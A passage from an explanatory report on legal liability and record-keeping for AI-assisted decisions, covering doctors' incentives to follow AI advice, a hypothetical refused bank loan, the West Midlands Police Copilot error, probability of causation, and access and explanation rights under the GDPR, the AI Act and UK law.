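A written scenario is also much simpler than a trial, where jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with one another. People's opinions about responsibility may not predict how they would punish someone. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants thought selfish decision-makers were more responsible when they had followed advice from AI rather than from a person, but punished them equally in both cases.

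### The incentive for a doctor who disagrees

Even so, the results suggest that a doctor who doubts the AI's advice may be legally safer following it. Suppose the AI recommends a standard dose, the doctor prefers another, and exactly one of the two would harm the patient. Let *p* be the doctor's estimate of the chance that the AI's dose is harmful. Let *a* be the chance of being found liable for harm after following the AI, and *b* the chance after rejecting it. Following the AI is legally safer if *pa* < (1 − *p*)*b*, which means *p* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*).

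If *a* is 30% and *b* is 60% (invented figures), the threshold is two-thirds. A doctor who is 60% sure that the AI is wrong faces an 18% risk of liability if they follow its advice and a 24% risk if they reject it. But following the advice gives the patient a 60% chance of harm instead of 40%. If the doctor is 80% sure, rejecting the advice is better for both doctor and patient. Tobia and colleagues similarly say that a high enough risk of harm should outweigh the legal incentive to accept standard advice.

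For radiologists, the legally safest course is often to investigate whenever either they or the AI suspect a problem. If the AI flags an abnormality that the radiologist doesn't see, dismissing it is dangerous, while ordering another test rarely leads to a lawsuit. If the radiologist suspects something that the AI doesn't flag, agreeing with the AI is also risky, since half of the mock jurors blamed a radiologist who did so. Investigating in both cases would catch some illnesses that the radiologist or the AI had missed, but also lead to many unnecessary tests. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both jury studies, says the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe, and that patients face anxiety and further tests as a result.

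One small experiment suggests that radiologists respond to this incentive. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. The radiologists first read them without AI. The other three times, they saw results they believed came from AI, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. In one of these three sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved. In the other two, they said the results would be kept on file.

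Eight of the wrong results were false alarms. In these cases, the radiologists ordered unnecessary follow-up scans 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% with AI results that would not be saved, and 86.0% with AI results that would stay on file (when the AI did not mark the suspicious area). When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists also missed it 33.0% of the time if the result would stay on file and 26.7% if it would not, but this difference was not statistically significant.

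The prospect of a record therefore explains only about 5 of the 35 percentage points by which false alarms increased unnecessary scans, so persuasion or automation bias probably mattered more than fear of blame. The analysis covered only five radiologists at one site. None of them could be sued over the result, and real legal risk might have a larger effect. If so, keeping records for accountability would also discourage some people from disagreeing with the system.

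*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability also influences the hospitals that adopt AI tools and the developers that build them. To counter defensive agreement, a hospital could tell doctors that it will defend a well-reasoned disagreement with the AI. It could also have them record their own opinion before they see the AI's. The 2026 jury results suggest that this would also protect doctors in court, although the second reading would take more time.

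Fear for one's reputation can have the opposite effect. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) presents an economic model in which workers combine private information with an algorithm's forecast. Skilled workers sometimes have information that the algorithm lacks, which gives them good reason to override it. Less skilled workers would do better to follow it, but doing so can make them look unskilled, so some override good forecasts to hide their lack of ability. A loan officer who expects redundancies might do this even though the bank would defend any refusal the system recommended.

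Accountable people may also be more critical of algorithms. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla based an accounting experiment on this possibility in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They reasoned that people in high-accountability settings analyse information more closely, so a high but imperfect accuracy rate might draw their attention to the algorithm's errors. If that is right, accountability could reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad.

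### What real changes in the law would show

No study has yet measured error rates in AI-assisted decisions before and after a change in liability law. Tacconelli and colleagues note that there are too few real negligence cases about medical AI to study, and most malpractice claims settle out of court. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), an experiment due to run until December 2027, is testing how accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors affects people's reliance on it. This should help explain how people respond to accountability, but it won't show how a new legal duty would affect doctors or loan officers.

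Research on medicine without AI gives some reason to doubt that personal liability improves decisions. In 2019 Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in the American military health system who could sue for malpractice with others who couldn't. Hospitals spent about 5% less on patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Liability seems to have led doctors to provide more care without making patients better off. However, these doctors had no AI recommendation to follow or reject, and liability might do more good where a quick check can expose an error, as in the refused-loan case.

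A better test would follow hospitals that use the same AI system in two states, only one of which increases doctors' liability. Suppose doctors in that state catch 60% of the system's errors before the change and 72% after it, while in the other state the figure rises from 60% to 67%. If nothing else differed between the states, the law would account for five of the 12 percentage points. The researchers would also need to count unnecessary tests and good recommendations that doctors rejected, since these could outweigh the benefit.

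Researchers would also need to know who pays. Insurers cover most malpractice awards against American doctors, so a new liability rule might change premiums more than it changes how doctors read a scan. Researchers could not determine whether personal liability improves decisions from court records alone, because those records omit mistakes that nobody discovers and most of those that are too small to sue over, such as a £900 loss.

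## Can the AI's part in a decision be reconstructed?

A court or regulator first has to find out what happened with the refused loan, regardless of who should answer for it. Tracing means establishing after a decision whether and how people used an AI system in it, and what difference the system made. The system's automatic log can help, as can a decision record, which also covers what the person saw, thought and did, and the reasons they gave.

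### Four questions for an investigator

Asking whether AI was to blame for the refusal is too vague to guide an investigation. It helps to ask four narrower questions.

| Question | What a log can show | What else an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone use an AI system? | That someone used a system the bank keeps logs for | A statement from staff, who may have used another tool |
| What did the system produce? | The estimate and the recommendation, if the log stores them | A copy of the screen, which may have shown only part of the output |
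| Did the officer see the output and rely on it? | That the screen displayed it, and for how long | The officer's reasons, and what else the officer read |
| Would the decision have been different without it? | Very little | The officer's view before seeing the recommendation, or figures on comparable decisions |

Logs are most useful for finding out what the system produced. They are less reliable for finding out whether anyone used AI, because an empty log shows only that nobody used that particular system. If a bank officer pasted an applicant's letter into a chatbot on a phone, the bank's log would not record it.

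An investigator can also misjudge from a log how much an officer relied on the AI's recommendation. If the log shows that the officer had the letter open for 40 seconds, the officer may have read it or may have been talking to a colleague. An officer who glanced at the recommendation for two seconds may have followed it blindly or may already have decided to refuse.

The hardest question is whether the decision would have been different, because nobody made that other decision. The answer also depends on what replaces the actual advice in the comparison. Without any AI, the officer would still have found the unpaid debt in the credit file and might well have refused. With the same system and a correct file, the estimate would have been 6% and the screen would have shown a recommendation to approve. So the false debt may have changed the outcome even if the use of AI did not. An applicant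 suing the vendor over its screen would need to compare the actual decision with what the officer would have decided after seeing the same estimate and a warning that it depended on one debt.

### What to keep

Business software often logs what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but omits much of what shaped the result, as Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026). To reconstruct the refusal fully, the bank would need to keep:

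- the version of the model, because the vendor may have replaced it by the time anyone complains
- the exact input, which for a language model includes the prompt and any documents the software retrieved and added to it
- the model's output, the settings, the 12% cut-off and any processing between the model and the screen
- what the screen showed, including any warning or error rate
- the officer's own view before the recommendation appeared
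- the documents the officer opened, and the officer's reasons for refusing
- any later change to the decision or the file, with its date and author

With the version, the input and the settings, the vendor could rerun the application without the false debt and confirm that the estimate falls to 6%. This works well for a conventional scoring model, which normally produces the same estimate from the same data. But a language model may produce a different output from the same prompt, and its provider may have withdrawn the old version. The bank should therefore store the original output rather than count on reproducing it.

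The ICO's *Documentation* guidance suggests that organisations track each version of a model, so that they can explain why its result might differ from a later version's, and that they document how they present error rates and uncertainty to the people who use the results. But organisations may decide which items they need, and the list does not include what an individual officer thought before seeing the result.

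The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, describes common requirements and a shared information model for recording events automatically. If the vendor and the bank both followed it, an investigator could match their logs more easily. The bank would still have to work out how its officers should record their reasons, because neither the draft nor the AI Act's logging duties cover this.

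### Reviewability and provenance

Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh proposed a broader approach in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They call a process reviewable if its records let someone assess both the process as a whole and individual decisions. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision and seldom whether the decision was right. A court might ask whether the official considered everything relevant, relied on accurate facts, or handed the whole decision to someone else. It can usually answer these questions without understanding how a model works internally.

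Cobbe and colleagues think the method of review used in public law would also work for private companies, though they don't propose holding companies to public law's standards. They divide the process into four stages. Commissioning includes defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying the system. Model building runs from collecting data to testing. Decision-making covers how people use the system and what follows, and investigation covers audits and disclosure. In the refused-loan case, the most revealing document might be the staffing plan that allowed six minutes per file, which belongs to the organisation's side of the process and wouldn't appear in any log of the scoring system.

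Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can point to the wrong source of a problem. A log that showed only the 20% estimate would direct attention to the vendor. If everything is recorded, the people judging the decision may be unable to find what matters, and an organisation can exploit this by burying an awkward document among thousands of others. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records to be accurate, comprehensible, relevant to whoever must judge the decision, and detailed enough for that purpose but no more. A regulator comparing lenders and a court deciding one applicant's claim would need different records.

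Provenance records make the relevant part of a decision easier to find by storing the decision as a network of data, activities and people, with links that show what each activity used and produced. *Cracking the black box* (Krause, 2022) describes a network that researchers at King's College London and the University of Southampton built with the ICO for a hypothetical lender, using the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV-DM data model. The full network would have overwhelmed most readers, so the team defined 13 categories of explanation and used software to turn the relevant links into ordinary sentences. A user could ask which credit scores the lender had used, or whether a person had been involved.

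For the refused loan, the network would link the false debt to the estimate, the estimate to the recommendation, and the recommendation to the refusal. When the credit bureau corrected the file, the bank could follow the links forward and find every other decision that had used the same entry. Separate logs would make that search much slower. But the last link would show only that the officer had the recommendation when refusing the loan, not how much it influenced the decision. A link would also be missing wherever someone copied text from one program into another without noting its source.

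### The match that never took place

Something similar happened at West Midlands Police before and after the ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters. The Home Affairs Committee and a letter from Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, document the case unusually well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The force holds a video meeting with Dutch police about disorder around a match in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
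| 7 October | The force briefs the safety panel orally |
| 10 October | A commander's letter to the panel's chair makes inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the panel advises that no away fans should attend |
| 24 October | The force gives the panel a written report that mentions an earlier match against West Ham, which never took place |
| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi Tel Aviv without away fans |
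| 1 December | The chief constable, Craig Guildford, tells MPs that the false reference came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI and blames a Google search |
| 12 January | Guildford writes to MPs that the reference came from Microsoft Copilot |
| 14 January | Cooke reports that an interviewee had traced the error to Copilot |

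Six weeks passed between Guildford's first denial and public confirmation that someone had used AI. The inspectors learned this from an interviewee, who called the match "an AI hallucination". Guildford said he had learned of it while the force was responding to the inspection. Neither account mentions a log. The Home Affairs Committee later saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not know about it at first. Others in the force knew by 6 January. The committee accepted that Guildford had not intended to mislead MPs, but criticised the failure to check before answering a second time.

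Less is public about what Copilot produced. Cooke quotes the false sentence from the police report, which dated the match to 9 November 2023, but not the search or Copilot's answer. Outsiders therefore have only the interviewee's word that Copilot invented the match, and can't rule out that somebody misread its answer.

The same police report said that 5,000 police had been on duty in Amsterdam, an error that apparently came from a person. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford described the figure as a "professional assumption". In the report, this error looked no different from the invented match. A source for each claim would have let readers tell the two apart and might have helped them notice both.

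The panel relied on Copilot's output without knowing it, and some of the senior officers probably did too. The force's leadership had approved the written report, but some of the report's contents had not gone through the force's intelligence staff, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had not helped prepare it. People can evidently rely on AI without seeing an AI system, because its output may reach them as a colleague's research.

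The invented match came too late to cause the original advice, so it could at most have affected the panel's reconsideration on 24 October. The IOPC said in its August 2026 update that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban, a description that fits the reconsideration but not the original advice.

The claims about Amsterdam could have mattered more, because the force's view of events there was the "tipping point" in its decision to recommend a ban. The commander's letter of 10 October said that people had been thrown into the river and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that the one person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter. The Home Affairs Committee attributes some of the letter's questionable claims to an AI search.

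On the other hand, the force had begun to change its mind after the video meeting on 1 October, and by 8 October a commander was asking the panel to review whether away fans should attend. Cooke found that confirmation bias had influenced the force, meaning officers gave too much weight to evidence that supported what they already expected. If so, the AI search may only have strengthened a recommendation the force would have made anyway.

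Poor records of human conversations make this hard to settle. Nobody recorded the meeting with the Dutch police. An officer took handwritten notes, turned them into an email and threw the notes away, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. The force also produced some records long after the events. Even a perfect Copilot log would have left this gap, because measuring the effect of the search requires knowing what officers believed before it.

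The IOPC has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, including emails, messages and minutes. Besides its allegations about the staff member's AI searches, it alleges that a senior officer did not make sure the written report was accurate and that Guildford may not have scrutinised it properly. Notices of investigation do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

In March 2026, Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported that the force's temporary suspension of Copilot was still in place. The inspectorate's final report followed in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report recommended that chief constables put robust checks on intelligence work done with AI. The report also called for new guidance that panel members and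 event organisers should declare their use of AI tools and have a person verify the results.

Declarations would help investigators if people made them honestly. But where an organisation bans a tool, anyone who admits using it also admits breaking the rules, so a ban may lead people to hide their use. At least one force besides West Midlands has this problem. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported in October that a senior Derbyshire detective was under investigation over the alleged use of Copilot in criminal cases.

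### The school in Minab

Outsiders know much less about AI's role in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

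Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision, which may be true but does not show what that person had seen or how far they relied on it. When a model runs inside another company's product, its developer may have no log of how the customer used it. The Pentagon may know more than it has published, but the public still does not know whether anyone used Claude in this strike.

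### The chance that the advice caused a refusal

When no record shows whether advice changed a particular decision, figures on many decisions can at least give a probability that it did. Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000) calls this the "probability of necessity". In the loan case, it is the chance that an officer who had the advice and refused the loan would not have refused without the advice.

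Take two groups of 100 comparable loan applications. In the first group, officers decide without AI advice and refuse 20. In the second, they receive advice and refuse 30. Assume for now that the advice never turns a refusal into an approval. Officers would then have refused 20 of the 30 anyway, and the advice caused the other ten refusals. For any one of the 30 refused applicants, the chance that the advice made the difference is

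(0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30 = 1/3.

A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a probability of one third is too low. For the probability to pass 50%, the refusal rate with advice would have to exceed 40%, which is double the 20% rate without it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often applied this test, a relative risk above 2, in deciding legal responsibility.

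The test gives all-or-nothing results. If officers with advice refused 39 applicants, none of the 39 could prove causation from these figures, although the advice caused 19 of the refusals. If they refused 41, all 41 could prove it, although officers would have refused 20 of them anyway.

The assumption that advice never helps an applicant is also unrealistic. An officer who was going to refuse a loan might see a low estimate and approve it. Suppose the advice leads officers to approve five of the 20 applicants they would otherwise have refused. Then only 15 of the 30 refusals would have happened anyway, and the chance that the advice caused any given refusal rises from one third to one half. If the advice led officers to approve all 20, it would have caused all 30 refusals. Without the assumption, the chance could therefore be anywhere from one third to certainty. A court that requires the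 refusal rate to have doubled may reject claims that are more likely than not to be true.

The calculation also requires the two groups to be comparable. If the bank provided advice mainly on weaker applications, officers might have refused 26 of that group even without it. The advice would then account for only four of the 30 refusals, or 13%. The bank could avoid this problem by withholding advice on randomly chosen applications, though some applicants might object to being part of an experiment.

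An applicant can sometimes make a stronger case by comparing only applications similar to their own. Suppose ten applications in each group involve a disputed debt, and officers refuse one of the ten without advice and six of the ten with it. For a refused applicant with a disputed debt, the chance that they would not have been refused without the advice is at least (6 − 1)/6, or 83%. For the other refused applicants, the lower bound is (24 − 19)/24, or 21%. The bank could calculate these figures only if its records identified disputed debts.

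Random variation could explain the whole difference between 20 and 30 refusals in groups this small. With 1,000 applications in each group and the same refusal rates, the one-third estimate would have a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 43%. Courts may also hesitate to decide one person's case on group statistics alone, which several judges of the UK Supreme Court warned against in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011).

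### What the officer thought beforehand

If officers recorded their view before the recommendation appeared, the record would provide evidence about the individual case. For example, the officers who received advice could first have recorded a provisional decision on each of their 100 applications.

| Provisional view | Refused after advice | Approved after advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 14 | 6 | 20 |
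| Approve | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If the officers would have kept to their provisional views without the advice, it caused 16 of the 30 refusals, or 53%. The advice therefore more likely than not caused any given refusal, even though the refusal rate rose by only half. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives formulas for narrowing the range with extra information about each case, and notes that the probability can exceed 50% when the relative risk is below 2. In this example, the provisional views narrow the range to a single figure.

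The individual records give each of the 16 applicants whom the officer had meant to approve strong evidence that the advice mattered, but they give almost none to the 14 whom the officer had already meant to refuse. Such records can also help defendants. If the officer in the refused-loan case had written "refuse, unpaid debt" before seeing the estimate, the vendor could argue that its screen had changed nothing. The applicant would then do better to ask why the officer ignored the letter and why the credit bureau supplied a false debt.

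A provisional view is an imperfect guide to what the officer would have decided without AI. An officer who knows that a recommendation is coming may read the file less carefully, or write "approve" every time to save effort. Officers may also change their minds for reasons other than the recommendation, such as noticing a second debt, so they should record why. The software must save the provisional view before it displays the recommendation, so that officers can't adjust it to match.

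Asking officers for a first view may also improve their decisions, so a bank can't use these records to measure exactly how much the AI's advice influenced them before the practice began.

### The price of fuller records

The time costs fairly little. If each provisional view took 30 seconds, the bank would spend about £12,500 a year on its 50,000 applications, at £30 an hour. Written reasons that took another minute would add £25,000. By comparison, the 200 people it wrongly refuses each year pay £180,000 in extra interest. The bank could use the records to identify which of those refusals its system had caused, although records alone would not prevent them.

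Privacy is a more serious problem. A full record would include the applicant's finances and perhaps a letter that mentions an illness or a divorce. If the officer used a language model, the stored prompt might repeat all of it. The longer the bank keeps such records, the more of them hackers could steal or employees could read out of curiosity. But deleting them after six months could destroy the evidence long before anyone makes a claim, since people in England generally have six years to sue for negligence. The bank could reduce the risk to privacy by storing one copy of each document and linking to it, and by restricting access until somebody complains.

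Very detailed records of decision-making also give staff reason to worry. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records raise concerns about surveillance. A record of how long each officer spends on a letter could show that six minutes per file is too little, but a manager could also use it to discipline the slowest reader. Officers might also become more reluctant to disagree with the system if their managers could look up every disagreement. Bernstein and colleagues saw a hint of this effect in their small chest X-ray experiment.

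Written reasons can also become a formality. Officers with six minutes per file might paste "risk above cut-off, no mitigating circumstances" into every refusal. They might also ask a chatbot to draft the reasons, and then the AI's part in the decision record would need tracing too. The bank could check for this when it plants false debts in old files to test its officers. An officer who writes "all documents considered" on a file containing a letter that explains the debt has either not read the letter or not understood it. A short form with a specific question, such as which document most favoured the applicant, might work better than a longer one.

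The bank needs every item for only some applications. The ICO suggests less detail for systems that recommend groceries or films than for those used in recruitment, and a bank could make similar distinctions among loans. It might keep the system's log for all applications, but ask officers for a provisional view and reasons only on files with a letter or a disputed debt, plus a random tenth of the rest. It would have to choose those files before anyone decided them, because an officer can't reliably remember, when a complaint arrives months later, what they thought before seeing the recommendation.

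## Who has a legal right to the records?

Even if the bank kept everything an investigator would need to reconstruct the refusal, the applicant would still need a legal right to see it. Several laws provide one, but those written for automated decisions mostly cover the score, and the applicant also wants to know why the officer ignored the letter.

### Asking the bank for a copy

The cheapest route in Europe is an access request under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in amended form after Brexit. Anyone may ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Requests are normally free, and the organisation has one month to answer, or three in complicated cases. The applicant could ask the bank for the credit data and the estimate, and the credit bureau for its file on them.

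The request may also cover the officer's notes. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a note such as "letter unconvincing, refuse" is the applicant's personal data. But the court had held earlier, in *YS* (2014), that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not the applicant's personal data, although the analysis contained facts about the applicant that were. The officer's interpretation of the bank's lending policy might therefore stay private.

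The applicant may be able to see part of the log too. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The CJEU held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted it, but not their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. If the bank in the loan case logs when officers open documents, the applicant could probably find out whether anyone opened the letter.

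An access request covers only records that exist. If the officer wrote nothing down, Article 15 doesn't oblige the bank to ask the officer for reasons and pass them on. The bank may also withhold material to protect trade secrets or other people's rights, but it can't refuse everything on those grounds.

### The word "solely"

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those covered by Article 22. Article 22 restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In most cases the person can demand that a human review the decision.

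Because an officer signed the refusal, the bank could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply and that it doesn't have to explain the score. If that argument succeeds, the applicant learns least about the system when a person and the system decided together.

Courts can treat a decision as automated even when a person has signed it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers whom it suspected of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but it had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had or that their part was much more than symbolic. The court treated the deactivations as automated decisions, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation. Uber had to produce evidence about its reviewers because it was relying on their involvement. A bank that relied on its officer's judgement might have to produce similar evidence.

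### When the score is the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, goes further. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When OQ asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information that lenders used to make their own decisions.

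The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm TLT, the court relied on the finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

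SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, whereas the bank in the loan case runs the vendor's software itself. The applicant could argue that this makes no difference, since the officer relied on the estimate just as OQ's lender had relied on SCHUFA's score. The bank could reply that the ruling was meant to stop a company that produces scores from avoiding responsibility because another company makes the decision. The applicant's argument seems stronger, because without it a lender could avoid the ruling by doing its own scoring.

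The applicant would also have to show how strongly the bank's officers rely on the score. If they refused 97 of every 100 applications that the system recommended refusing, the ruling would probably apply. Of the two, only the bank has that figure. A high agreement rate doesn't prove that officers are careless, but the applicant doesn't have to prove that to get an explanation.

### Dun & Bradstreet and trade secrets

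The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the SCHUFA ruling left open how much a company has to explain. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts how a mobile phone company refused an applicant, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check, even though CK's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, owed CK more information. The Vienna city authority then declined to enforce that finding, and the dispute over enforcement reached the CJEU.

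The court held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles" it had actually applied to CK's data, in a form CK could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, and the agency did not necessarily have to disclose its algorithm. The court suggested that one way to explain a result is to tell people how different data would have changed it. In the loan case, the bank could say that the estimate was 20% with the unpaid debt and would have been 6% without it. The applicant would then know which entry to dispute, and the bank would have revealed almost nothing about the vendor's model.

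A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed review. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. Trade secrecy is therefore a weaker defence in Europe than it was in *Loomis*, where the defendant never learned how the developer had calculated his risk scores.

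Neither SCHUFA nor Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the reasoning of the companies that used its scores. An applicant who successfully relied on both rulings would understand the 20% estimate but not know why the officer accepted it.

### A 2026 ruling and a stalled amendment

In March 2026 the CJEU held in *Brillen Rottler* that a company may refuse even a person's first access request as excessive if the company proves that the request has an abusive purpose, such as manufacturing a claim for compensation. This is unlikely to affect a rejected applicant who wants to understand and check the decision, because that is the purpose of the right of access.

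The European Commission had proposed larger changes in November 2025. It wanted to let companies justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. In February, member states discussed a compromise text that appeared to leave Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

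These amendments are separate from the changes to the AI Act that entered into force in July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirmed then that the GDPR proposals were still being negotiated. In Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), lawyers expected an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision, even if only partly, on output from a system listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

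Article 86 of the AI Act suits AI-assisted decisions better than the GDPR does. The "main elements of the decision" could well include the officer's reasons, since a bank that described only the score would explain the recommendation but not the refusal. However, a recital to the Act refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, and a bank could argue that its officer relied on the whole file. Article 86 also gives the applicant an explanation rather than documents, and the bank may write that explanation months after the decision.

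Article 86 applies only if no other EU law already provides the same right. A contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may therefore add little to the GDPR. That is likely for fully automated decisions. But when a person has genuinely taken part in the decision, the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply, so Article 86 adds the most in those cases.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks for guidelines to make the right to explanation more useful. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, wants deployers to explain their decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse. It also thinks an explanation should let people recognise a breach of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to the authority that enforces it. To meet this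 standard, an explanation would have to include the officer's six minutes per file.

### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives that date for the Act in general, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III and don't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. A bank can therefore say that it has no high-risk system yet and doesn't have to give anyone an explanation.

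An applicant could reply that the legislators chose which provisions to postpone and did not include Article 86, and that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The bank's reading is probably safer to plan around, because Article 86 depends on a category that the postponed rules create.

Some applicants may have to wait much longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes an exemption for unchanged designs already on the market. The exemption covers the whole Act, so it appears to include Article 86. If the vendor never redesigns the bank's scoring product, the applicant may never gain this right.

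Borrowers in the EU have a better option under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. If a lender's credit assessment "involves" automated processing, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including how the processing affected the decision. The borrower can also give their own view and ask the lender to review a refusal. They have these rights even if an officer signed the decision. If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, borrowers there may be unable to enforce it against a private bank.

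### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The invented bank is British, so neither the AI Act nor the new credit directive helps its applicant. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, and ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

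The bank must give the applicant information about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention, but only if the officer's involvement was not meaningful. The Act also relaxed the old restrictions. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide these safeguards, although stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records.

The British test can lead to a different result from the SCHUFA ruling. If a bank officer reads every document and still follows 97% of the system's recommendations to refuse, a court applying SCHUFA might find that the bank draws strongly on the score, while a British court could find that the officer's involvement was meaningful. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

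The British test addresses more directly than the other whether the officer really decided, but it is harder for an outsider to use. The applicant would need to know how long the officer spent on the file, whether the officer read the letter and whether officers are free to disagree, and the bank holds that information. The data protection regulator can demand it, but the applicant must first persuade the regulator to investigate.

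For a £900 loss, a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service is probably more practical. It costs the customer nothing, and the ombudsman can legally require the bank to provide documents and information, which could include the officer's notes and the staffing plan. But the ombudsman decides what to ask for, and a customer who doesn't suspect that the officer ignored the letter may not think to raise it.

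### What the UnitedHealth patients obtained

People who sue can demand evidence from their opponents, a process called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. Courts can order it only for a claim that the law recognises. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, for instance, lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence, but it doesn't cover purely financial loss like the applicant's. In England, a £900 claim would normally go through the small claims procedure, where each side usually has to hand over only the documents it intends to rely on.

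Larger cases can reach many more records. In 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, alleging that it had used a program called nH Predict, in place of doctors, to stop paying for care in nursing facilities. The court dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law displaced them. Two contract claims survived because the insurer's own documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case now depends on whether people made them.

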